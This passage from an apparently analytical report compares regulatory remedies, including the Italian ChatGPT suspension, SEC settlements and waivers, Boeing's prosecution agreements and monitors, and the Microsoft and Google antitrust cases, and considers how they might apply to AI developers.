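Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 shows the remedy working about as well as it can. On 30 March, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and service resumed on 28 April with fuller privacy notices, a question about age, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain the model. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

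Suspensions work quickly because the company loses income while the dispute continues. During an ordinary investigation it keeps earning, so delay helps it, as it has helped Meta since 2023. If a suspended service normally earns $1 million a day, a company that makes the required changes in a month loses $30 million, while one that argues for a year loses $365 million. As with deletion, the authority doesn't need to estimate the company's gain, and the company largely decides how long the suspension lasts.

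A suspension puts less pressure on a business that loses money. Cruise was spending heavily on its taxis, so parking them saved cash in the short run, though the company lost ground to Waymo. For a developer that loses money on a chatbot, the main harm from a short suspension in one country might be bad publicity.

A permit also lets a regulator restrict a company's operations without stopping them completely. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV had the company halve its fleet while the agency investigated. After the October crash, Cruise could still test in California with a person at the wheel. A regulator can also restore access in steps, checking the results of each before allowing the next. Malaysia and Indonesia gave up most of this advantage when they went from blocking Grok completely to restoring normal service based on promises.

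The main objection to suspension is that it comes before anyone has proved a violation, so a mistaken suspension harms users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT suspension and then recovered. They also found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, which probably explains part of the recovery.

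California could act within three weeks because nobody may run a driverless taxi there without a permit. Shops generally don't need a permit to use face recognition, and companies don't need one to launch a chatbot, although newer laws on the most capable models are an exception. Without a permit to suspend, authorities have to find another party that can restrict access. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block X, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it, but only in the most serious cases. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom has weaker powers over Grok's separate website than over X, because British law restricts action against standalone chatbots. A company could exploit this by moving a troublesome feature from its social network to its chatbot site.

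Cruise's suspension was easy to enforce because a taxi has to be in San Francisco to carry passengers there. But a chatbot's users can reach a blocked service through a VPN, and someone who wants to make a fake nude from a photo can run a freely available image model on a home computer. While a developer keeps its model on its own servers, an authority can press it to switch off a feature for everyone at once. After the developer publishes the model's weights, a suspension stops only the developer's own service.

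## Securities fraud and corporate crime: repeat offenders, monitors and Boeing

Most companies need no permit that an authority could suspend. When such a company breaks the law, the authority often accepts a promise to behave better, backed by a threat of punishment. US financial regulators and prosecutors have settled cases this way for decades, and their records show how often companies break the promise.

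### Promises not to do it again

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can bring only civil cases. In a fraud case, it can seek a penalty and the company's gains from the fraud, and ask a court for an injunction against breaking the same law again. It can also try to bar individuals from running public companies or working in the securities industry.

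The injunction adds little because fraud is already illegal. Its main use is to let a judge punish a repeat offender for contempt of court, but the SEC has seldom asked for that. In October 2011 the agency accused Citigroup of selling investors a bundle of debts without properly disclosing that the bank had helped choose the debts and had bet against them. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012). Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the settlement and noted that the SEC had not tried to enforce such an injunction against a financial institution for at least ten years. An appeals court later overturned his decision. Citigroup had made about $160 million on the deal, so by the earlier rule a $285 million payment would deter a bank only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 56%.

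A Bloomberg columnist pointed out that this was the fifth time in eight years that the same Citigroup subsidiary had settled a case under the same law and promised not to break it again. CJR (2011) reported that the New York Times then examined 15 years of enforcement and found at least 51 cases, at 19 Wall Street firms, in which the SEC concluded that a firm had broken an antifraud law after agreeing never to do so. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, replied that the promises did deter, and that the agency considered earlier violations when it set penalties.

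The 51 cases show that the promises often fail, but they don't show that the promises have no effect, because nobody knows how often the same firms would have broken the law without them. Large firms also have more chances to offend. Suppose each division of a company has a 1% chance each year of committing a violation that the SEC detects. A company with one division has about a 5% chance of at least one in five years. A bank with 50 divisions has a 92% chance, even though its divisions are no less honest.

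Large firms may also be punished more lightly. The US government does not measure corporate crime, so Lund and Sarin, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, used reports of suspicious transactions, consumer complaints and whistleblowers' tips as substitutes. They found that all three had risen, as had repeat offending by public companies. The repeat offenders were much larger than other violators but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. Better reporting channels might explain some of the rise in complaints, but they would not explain the smaller fines.

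### Waivers

A company that settles a securities fraud case may automatically lose the right to sell new shares or bonds without waiting for SEC review, its protection from some lawsuits over mistaken forecasts, or its right to manage mutual funds. But the SEC can waive these consequences. Wyatt (2012) reported in the New York Times that the agency had spared financial companies these or other sanctions nearly 350 times in a decade. JPMorgan Chase had settled six fraud cases in 13 years and received at least 22 waivers, partly by arguing that it had a strong record of compliance.

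Meredith Cross, the SEC official responsible for corporate finance, said the waivers were meant to protect investors. That concern is reasonable, since a bank that misled mortgage buyers has not necessarily misreported its own accounts, and delaying its bond sales hurts shareholders who did nothing wrong. But routine waivers remove most of the deterrent. If losing a privilege would cost a bank $200 million and it expects a waiver nine times in ten, its expected loss is only $20 million. An automatic ban on government contracts for AI developers that commit violations would have the same weakness if agencies depended on those developers and could waive the ban.

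### What the market takes

A company may lose far more when the public learns of a fraud than it pays in fines. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. They measured how much each company's market value fell as the news came out, then subtracted the amounts due to legal penalties and to correcting the false accounts. They treated the rest as lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher costs of borrowing and doing business. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and lost reputation cost more than 7.5 times as much.

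For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08, according to a summary from the University of Washington. Of the additional loss, $0.36 came from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of frauds at large US public companies come to light. With that chance of being caught, a company that faced only legal penalties would gain about 55 cents on average for each dollar by which it inflated its market value, if that dollar is counted as a gain. Once lost reputation is included, it would lose 36 cents.

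The reputational figure is uncertain because it includes everything the other two parts don't explain. For example, some of it may reflect investors discovering that the managers were incompetent as well as dishonest.

The size of the loss also depends on whom the company harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied penalties imposed by UK financial regulators and found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but found no such loss when it hurt outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) reached a similar result for US environmental violations. Legal penalties explained most of the fall in share value, and the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

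Reputation may not discipline AI developers well, because the people whose photographs or books they take are usually not their customers. A hospital might drop a supplier that lied about the accuracy of its diagnostic software, but it has less reason to care where the training images came from.

Most AI developers also have no publicly traded shares, although Google and Meta do. A private developer can still lose customers or face investors who demand better terms, but no daily share price shows the damage to its managers or to researchers. Anthropic raised money soon after it agreed to settle the piracy case, which suggests that its investors were not very worried.

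### Do other companies notice?

The best evidence that enforcement deters other companies comes from Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015). They found that after a company admitted its published accounts were wrong, others in the same industry or area became more likely to start manipulating their own earnings, unless the first company had faced SEC action or a shareholder lawsuit.

Their comparison is more informative than a count of repeat offenders because it includes both companies that saw a neighbour punished and companies that saw one go unpunished. But the SEC does not choose its cases at random, and the frauds it pursues may be ones that nobody would have copied anyway.

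Becker (2015), a former general counsel of the SEC, thinks the agency would gain little from larger penalties and should punish more violations, faster. This is a practitioner's observation rather than research, but it is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on detection and the Clarifai example of delay.

### Barring individuals

When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost, while the managers responsible may keep their salaries and bonuses. Lund and Sarin therefore recommend penalties for guilty individuals and for the top executives who make their crimes possible.

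Managers whom the authorities do name often face serious consequences. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people held responsible for false accounts. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal charges. There is much less evidence on whether formally barring managers deters others.

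A bar on serving as a director or officer covers public companies, so a barred executive could generally still run a private AI developer. Regulators may also accept less than a full bar. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over tweets about taking Tesla private and asked the court to bar him. He settled, paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive.

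### Deferred prosecution and monitors

The Justice Department handles criminal cases and often uses deferred prosecution agreements like Cruise's for large companies. It also uses non-prosecution agreements, which are similar but involve no pending charge. Prosecutors became warier of convicting large companies after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. Supporters of these agreements also argue that the government's bargaining power lets it demand changes inside a company (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019).

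In 2021, companies paid an average of about $142 million under these agreements and about $11 million in other settlements, according to Haugh and McCartney (2024). The gap is probably due more to the size of the companies than to harsher treatment.

Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) identified 38 corporations that faced new federal criminal enforcement after receiving a leniency agreement. The group, which campaigns against corporate leniency, concludes that these agreements do not prevent repeat offending. But it does not compare these corporations with similar ones that pleaded guilty, and a fair comparison group would be hard to find. Public Citizen also reports that about 70% of the corporations the government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, whereas most repeat offenders with leniency agreements were large multinationals.

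In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. The share of earlier offenders that broke the law again could be higher or lower. A department memo the following year discouraged prosecutors from giving the same company successive agreements.

Some agreements require a monitor, often a former prosecutor with a team of lawyers and accountants. The team interviews employees, tests the company's controls and recommends changes, then returns to check whether the company has made them. The company usually proposes candidates, prosecutors approve one, and the company pays the monitor. Monitors who hope for more such work therefore have a reason not to upset companies, though those who charge by the hour also have a reason to keep finding problems.

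The department has changed its policy on monitors twice since 2018. Guidance that year treated them as the exception, Monaco withdrew that position in 2021, and in May 2025 the department again told prosecutors to use them sparingly.

Nobody has good evidence on whether monitors reduce crime. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office urged the Justice Department to measure whether its agreements with companies worked. Monitors' reports normally go only to prosecutors and the company. In 2017 an appeals court kept secret a monitor's report on HSBC, a bank that had settled a money-laundering case. Publishing the reports would help, but comparisons between companies with and without monitors would still be skewed, because prosecutors tend to appoint monitors at the companies they trust least.

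### Boeing

In 2021 prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need a monitor. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to nearly the whole range of flying speeds. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who set pilot training requirements. The officials did not know that MCAS had been extended, so they did not require training in a flight simulator. Boeing estimated that this saved $243.6 million.

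Boeing's criminal fine was $243.6 million, which under the earlier rule is too little to deter a company with any chance of not being caught. The agreement totaled $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation to airlines, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them toward that amount. Another $500 million went to the victims' families. Counting the families' money, the payments would deter a company that put its chance of being caught above about one in three.

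Prosecutors said they did not require a monitor because the deception was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. They also said Boeing had started to improve its compliance programme and would report on its own progress. Yet the same agreement listed a 1989 conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. It also stated that Boeing had "frustrated" the investigation for its first six months.

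On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused door opening. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and had not refitted four bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody checked the work. Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge* reports that passengers have since brought more than a dozen lawsuits.

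In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out the reasons. Senior executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work, which makes defects more likely. Boeing had received numerous reports that employees were breaking its rules on recording removed parts. Workers at a South Carolina factory had marked steps as complete when they were not. No court has tested the department's conclusions. The 2025 document does not mention the door plug, but the problem with removal records closely matches that incident.

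Boeing had improved its compliance programme during those three years, mainly in how it communicated with regulators and customers. But it had not extended the programme far enough into the factory, and its compliance staff did not help assess the risks of out-of-sequence work. Boeing's certificates that each plane was safe to fly depended on the factory's records.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The deal included a second $243.6 million fine and at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, Fortune (2024) reported. That spending was about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on compliance, according to a Justice Department filing. The deal would also have given Boeing a monitor and barred the company from using attorney-client privilege to withhold information from the monitor, Manufacturing Dive reported.

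Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected Boeing's plea agreement in *Order* (2024). He objected that it tied the choice of monitor to the Justice Department's diversity policy and gave the court no role in choosing or supervising the monitor. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
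|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Outside check | None | Monitor for three years | Consultant for two years |
| Who chooses | Nobody to choose | The department, but Boeing could reject one of six candidates | Boeing proposes, the department approves |
| Must Boeing follow the advice? | No outside advice | Not as a condition of probation | No, but it must explain a refusal |

O'Connor thought the new agreement was worse. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with families who said Boeing needed an independent monitor. He called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. He still dismissed the charge, because precedent did not let him refuse merely over a disagreement with the prosecutors. Judges have broad power to reject a plea deal but very little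 power to stop prosecutors from dropping a case, so his rejection of the stronger settlement had cleared the way for this weaker one.

Some of the families appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the department's obligations under it. The court also said it had no power to review the dismissal on its merits. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023. The appeal ended in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors also charged one of the technical pilots, who argued that he was a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing, and a jury acquitted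 him.

It is hard to say whether a monitor would have prevented the door-plug failure. The FAA had been taking action over Boeing's rules for removing parts since 2019, so the company had been warned. A monitor looking for fraud might have stayed out of the factory, as Boeing's compliance staff largely did. The 2025 agreement forbids the consultant to review manufacturing decisions, leaving those to the FAA. Financial losses were not enough to make Boeing careful either, since the grounding of the 737 MAX after the crashes had already cost it around $20 billion.

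An AI developer that reports safety tests to a regulator relies on internal logs much as Boeing relies on factory records. As with Facebook's assessor, a monitor would have to check the work as well as the procedures, here by rerunning a random sample of completed tests. It should report the results to an authority that can impose a penalty without reopening a criminal case. Prosecutors may hesitate to seek to convict a developer whose models the government uses, and a developer that expects this has less reason to keep its promises.

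## Microsoft and Google: courts that chose supervision over a break-up

Boeing and the Justice Department negotiated their agreements, so no judge had to decide whether to reorganise the company, as one must when the government wins a monopoly case. Since 2000 the US government has won three large monopoly cases against technology companies and asked for a break-up in each. One judge ordered a break-up, but an appeals court overturned the order.

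### Microsoft's break-up, ordered and cancelled

In the 1990s more than 90% of personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, and developers wrote most of their software for it. Netscape's web browser threatened this position, because a program that runs in a browser can work on any operating system. Microsoft barred PC makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and made deals with internet providers to keep Netscape away from their customers. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998.

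After ruling against Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered it on 7 June 2000 to split into two companies, one selling Windows and the other selling everything else. The second company would have owned Office and had good reason to make it work on rival operating systems.

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but threw out the break-up order. Jackson had not held a hearing on the disputed facts about remedies or properly explained his choice, and the appeals court had rejected some of the violations behind the order. The court also removed him from the case for giving private interviews to reporters while the case was under way.

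The court required stronger proof to order a break-up than to find a violation. Nobody could know whether Netscape would have ended the dominance of Windows if Microsoft had left it alone. Conduct that seemed reasonably capable of helping to preserve the monopoly was enough for a violation, but a break-up required a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly. The court also noted that most companies broken up by courts had been formed by mergers, whereas Microsoft had grown as a single company and could not be divided in any obvious way.

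The Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up and settled in November 2001. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement a year later.

### A five-year decree that lasted eight and a half

The decree barred Microsoft from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software, and let PC makers hide Internet Explorer. Microsoft also had to license its communication protocols, the rules Windows computers follow when they exchange information with a server, for instance to log in, open a shared file or print. A competitor's server could not do these jobs properly without the protocols.

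A technical committee of three software experts checked Microsoft's compliance with the decree. Microsoft paid the experts and gave them access to its source code. They could investigate complaints and report to the government, but the decree barred them from testifying and barred the government from using their findings as evidence in court.

Microsoft began offering protocol licences in 2002, but the documents it supplied were too poor for competitors to rely on. The protocols had developed inside Windows over many years, and Microsoft had never written full descriptions of many of them. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to write software from them, and kept finding errors and gaps. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the material and accepted a two-year extension of the licensing duty, which had been due to end in November 2007. In January 2008 the judge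 extended most of the other terms to match. Several states had asked for this, while the Justice Department opposed it. Another extension took the decree to May 2011. Competitors spent most of the decree's term waiting for documents they should have had near the start.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered a similar disclosure in 2004 and used fines rather than extensions to enforce it.

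| Date | Reason | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Withholding server information and bundling a media player with Windows | €497 million |
| July 2006 | Incomplete server documentation | €280.5 million |
| February 2008 | Charging too much for the documentation | €899 million, later cut to €860 million |
| March 2013 | Failing to show a browser choice screen | €561 million |

The three fines for non-compliance came to about €1.7 billion after the appeal, more than three times the fine for the original violation. Microsoft did not comply with the 2004 disclosure order to the Commission's satisfaction until October 2007. The Commission also ordered Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without the media player. Microsoft charged the same price for it as for the full version, and almost nobody bought it.

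The choice screen came from a separate case, in which Microsoft promised in 2009 to show European Windows users a menu of rival browsers for five years. A Windows update dropped the menu in May 2011, and about 15 million users did not see it over the next 14 months. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission fined Microsoft about €37 for each of those users, which is probably more than the company could have earned by keeping them on its browser. But the Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports that it was complying. Any outsider could have tested whether the menu appeared, as with Grok's image filters, but no official did so for more than a year.

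### Did the Microsoft decree work?

By the time the decree ended, Windows still ran on about 90% of personal computers, but Internet Explorer had fallen from over 90% of browser use to about half. Google had become the dominant search engine and Apple was selling iPhones. Former FTC chairman William Kovacic told Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* that a number of observers think the 2002 remedy turned out much better than people first expected. On this view, Google could grow because Microsoft no longer dared to use Windows against it.

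There is some direct evidence that supervision helped Microsoft's competitors. In 2007 Google complained that the new version of Windows put its desktop search program at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to changes under the decree. Google also paid PC makers to install its software, and without the decree Microsoft might have punished them for accepting. The disclosure orders helped at least one competitor too. Samba is a free program that lets other companies' servers work with Windows. In December 2007, after Microsoft lost its European appeal, Samba's developers got the documents covered by the orders for a single payment of €10,000.

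D'Agostino's *Antitrust and Tech Giants* argues instead that Microsoft escaped with few consequences and that courts should break up technology companies more often. A commentary by CEPA, a policy institute, accepts that rivals broke Microsoft's hold on browsing and phones after the settlement, but mostly credits new technology. The phone market supports that explanation, because Microsoft lost there even though the decree dealt with personal computers.

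The ban on retaliation probably mattered more than the protocol licences, which took the most work and arrived late. It was also much easier to check, since a PC maker that lost its discount would know at once. Nobody can say how much of Google's growth depended on the ban. The decree did not protect competition for long in the next market, search, which Google went on to monopolise.

### Google Search: no sale of Chrome

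Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that these agreements illegally maintained its monopolies in search and search advertising. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for about 20% of US searches, and also the Android operating system if competition had not substantially increased after five years.

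In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta refused both. He found strong evidence that the agreements had helped Google keep its monopoly, but also that its search quality, innovation and brand had contributed. After two full trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to illegal conduct to satisfy the 2001 test.

He had other objections to the sale. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose any of the illegal restrictions. The case concerned only the US market, but more than 80% of Chrome's users are outside the United States. Chrome also depends on Google for sign-in, data storage, security and many other functions, so he doubted that a buyer could run it as well as Google does. Even the government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of market share to rivals. The government had also offered no evidence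 that a sale of Android was feasible.

Instead, Google may not make exclusive deals for Search, Chrome or its AI products, and its partners must be free to choose a different default each year. It must give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. It must also supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. Hammer's *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* notes that the data sharing is a one-time transfer, narrower than the government wanted. Mehta also refused to require choice screens like Microsoft's in Europe, partly because nobody had shown that they increase competition between search engines.

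The Google judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee will help enforce it. In December 2025, as Hammer reports, Judge Mehta gave Google an express right to object to the committee's decisions, although he worried about having to settle disputes over small details. He had already refused a general ban on circumventing the judgment, because an injunction must specify what it forbids. The committee is therefore left to check compliance with a list of duties, and a company that finds a way around them may not have violated the judgment.

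Google may also keep paying to be the default search engine, as long as the deal is not exclusive. Mehta thought a ban on payments might revive competition, but feared it would badly hurt companies that depend on the money, such as browser developers. Allowing these payments is the largest gap in the remedy, because Google can outbid smaller rivals every year with profits that its illegal agreements increased.

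### How AI entered the search case

No witness at the 2023 liability trial said that generative AI threatened search engines in the near term. At the 2025 remedies hearing, the first witness put generative AI at the centre of the case. Mehta wrote that the hearing had become partly about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI.

The change broadened the order in some respects. The ban on exclusive deals covers Gemini, Google's chatbot, and AI companies can qualify for the search data. Before the ruling, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Robust Google Search Antitrust Remedies for an Uncertain AI Future* described testimony supporting both measures. Google had recently paid Samsung "enormous sums" to install Gemini on its phones. An OpenAI executive testified that more than half of ChatGPT prompts would benefit from niche information found only in Google's index.

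But AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint, because it might weaken Google without a court's help. He did not think this had happened yet. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, but had not won a new default placement or, as far as he knew, gained any market share. He nevertheless allowed the payments to continue, partly because he hoped Google would not outbid its competitors in AI as it had in search.

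Google filed notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). The government and the states filed their own appeal on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*). The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled a hearing by 21 October, the date of the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Google argues that the remedies should not cover AI because AI was not part of the violation. The department replies that Microsoft had to disclose its server protocols even though its earlier failure to disclose them was not part of the finding against it.

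In its own appeal, the department asks for a ban on payments rather than a sale of Chrome, so a break-up is no longer at issue in the search case.

### Google's advertising exchange

The second Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers use an ad server to manage their space, and an exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together.

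PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) reports that the government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year, publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if competition had not returned after three years. According to Kirkwood's *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (2026), Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026 and called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed" in the opinion released two weeks later.

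Brinkema's reasons were mainly practical. PPC Land reports that she saw no obvious buyer and expected appeals to delay a sale for years, while conduct rules could begin to take effect within one year. A sale might also disrupt small publishers that use DFP for free. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) adds that she accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for unlawful tying, and that she thought AI might unsettle this market too.

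Montoya, who supported a break-up, objects to the point about buyers. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Few buyers would agree to pay billions for a company they had not inspected, so a judge who insists on a firm offer will rarely find a sale feasible. Brinkema could have ordered an inspection and an auction, then decided on the sale once she knew the bids.

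Google must now let rival ad servers receive AdX's bids in real time. It must also connect its products to Prebid, a widely used system for offering ad space to several exchanges at once. Publishers can take their data to a competing ad server. Google's tool for advertisers must not favour Google's exchange or ad server when it bids for most ad space on the open web.

These terms will run for six years. Montoya writes that the government asked for fifteen, although PPC Land gives ten for the conduct rules the government sought. Google's lawyer said the company could make the changes within 12 to 18 months. If the six years start before that work does, publishers will get the full benefit for as little as four and a half years. Microsoft's documentation took far longer than planned, and a similar delay here would use up most of the term. A French competition lawyer interviewed for Journal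 du Net's *Procès Google adtech* (2026) thinks the possibility of an extension may encourage Google to comply.

Montoya describes a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee, while Kirkwood describes an internal monitor that Google must appoint. A monitor appointed by Google would have the same conflict of interest as Facebook's assessor.

### New practices for old

The government's main argument for a sale was that Google would find new ways to favour itself. The history of the auctions shows how this can happen. Suppose a rival exchange offers $2.00 for an advertising space, and an advertiser on Google's exchange is willing to pay $3.00. Under a feature called Last Look, Google's exchange could see the $2.00 bid and win with $2.01. A publisher could protect itself by setting a higher minimum price for Google, say $2.80. In 2019 Google gave up Last Look but introduced Unified Pricing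 Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum for Google's exchange than for others and so removed their defence against Google's remaining advantages.

According to Montoya, the government presented evidence that Google had repeatedly adopted new tactics when it withdrew policies that customers found coercive, and had violated remedies ordered by competition authorities abroad. Brinkema gave this evidence little weight. She reasoned that courts do not impose structural remedies to provide "certainty" that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again.

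She is right that certainty is too much to ask, since almost any company keeps some incentive to break the law, but the government's evidence could matter without it. Mehta had written that courts order a break-up in cases like these only if milder remedies would probably fail, and a record of replacing dropped practices and violating earlier orders is some of the best evidence that they would.

Brinkema's order deals with part of the problem. It bans Last Look and removes the pricing rules. It also bars Google from favouring its own products when bidding, a broader duty that could cover tactics nobody has thought of yet but will be harder to enforce. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) quotes the government's warning that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". Google pointed out in its brief that the government's own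 lead economist had accepted, when Brinkema asked, that well-designed and well-enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary. That concession damaged the government's case, but it depends on the rules being enforced well.

Investors do not seem to regard either case as a serious threat. ABC News reported that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, had risen 45% since the search ruling, adding about $1.3 trillion to its value. Much of that rise reflects enthusiasm for AI, so it is weak evidence of what the search remedies will cost Google.

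The Justice Department praised the advertising remedies in September but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

### The European Commission's preference for a sale

The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for much the same conduct in advertising. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale of part of Google's services would end the conflict of interest. In its full decision, published in January 2026, the Commission said that Google's unusually close integration created a special risk of further violations, according to Crofts (2026) in *Google's adtech structure holds 'special risk' of reoffending, EU antitrust decision says*.

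That wording matters because, under EU law, the Commission can order a break-up only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Under the regulation, changing a company's existing structure is proportionate only where that structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated violations. The EU test therefore directly concerns the incentives that Brinkema treated as irrelevant.

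Even so, the Commission has not ordered a sale. Google proposed changes to its conduct in November 2025, and the Commission was still assessing them in September 2026. The Next Web reported that by then the complainants privately no longer expected a sale. Linklaters' *We need to talk* notes that no earlier EU antitrust decision had successfully forced one. Because the American court has refused to order a break-up, the Commission would also have to split a worldwide business on its own.

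### What a court would ask about an AI developer

US agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third was the FTC's case against Meta, in which the judge found no current monopoly and so never considered remedies.

Microsoft and Google were monopoly cases, and most safety or data violations by an AI developer would fall under other laws. A government lawyer would first have to find a law that allows a court to restructure the company. A judge with that power would probably still look to the Microsoft and Google rulings, since there is little other precedent.

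The first obstacle would be causation. In the earlier example, if the doctors' transcripts supplied most of the medical assistant's value, the link between the violation and the business would be stronger than in either Google case. But a frontier developer that had trained on some unlawful data could answer as Google did, by pointing to its engineers, computing power and everything it had obtained lawfully.

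The government would also have to show that milder orders would probably fail, and its best evidence would be an earlier order that had failed. In *United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the Supreme Court told a trial judge to consider stronger measures against a monopolist because a decree had not restored competition after ten years. This suggests that the government should first ask for a conduct order with measurable goals and a fixed review date. Both Google judges refused to order a future sale in advance, so the government would have to return to court with evidence of what had gone wrong. Ten years is far too long to wait when a technology is changing quickly, and even two or three years might be too long.

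The next question is whether the parts could survive on their own. An AI model is easier to separate than Chrome in one respect, because a developer can give a buyer a complete copy. But running and improving the model takes computing power and specialised staff, which a developer's products usually share. The seller would also still have the original, so if the court was concerned that the model was dangerous, a sale without deletion would leave two companies with it.

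An authority worried about safety would probably argue mainly from the developer's incentives, as Chopra did when he said Facebook's advertising business gave it a reason to collect data. Brinkema's reasoning would make that argument hard to win in court. A settlement avoids the problem because a company can agree to changes that no judge would impose. AT&T accepted its break-up in the 1980s through a settlement. But a developer with good lawyers knows that courts rarely order break-ups, and would have little reason to agree to one unless it feared something worse.

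In the search appeal, the Justice Department cites a 1961 Supreme Court case about the chemical company DuPont to argue that a judge must first identify the remedies that would work, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between them. Mehta had refused to ban payments largely because of the harm to Google's partners. If the D.C. Circuit accepts the department's argument, and other courts extend it beyond antitrust, an AI developer fighting a restructuring order would have to show that a milder order would work as well, not just that thousands of businesses rely on its model.

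## The Bell break-up, Live Nation and the counted record of divestitures

AT&T settled two antitrust suits that sought to break it up. The 1956 settlement made it share its inventions but left the company whole, while the 1982 settlement split it. AT&T dominated the same industry both times, so the two cases allow an unusually close comparison of a conduct remedy with a structural one.

### Free patents in 1956

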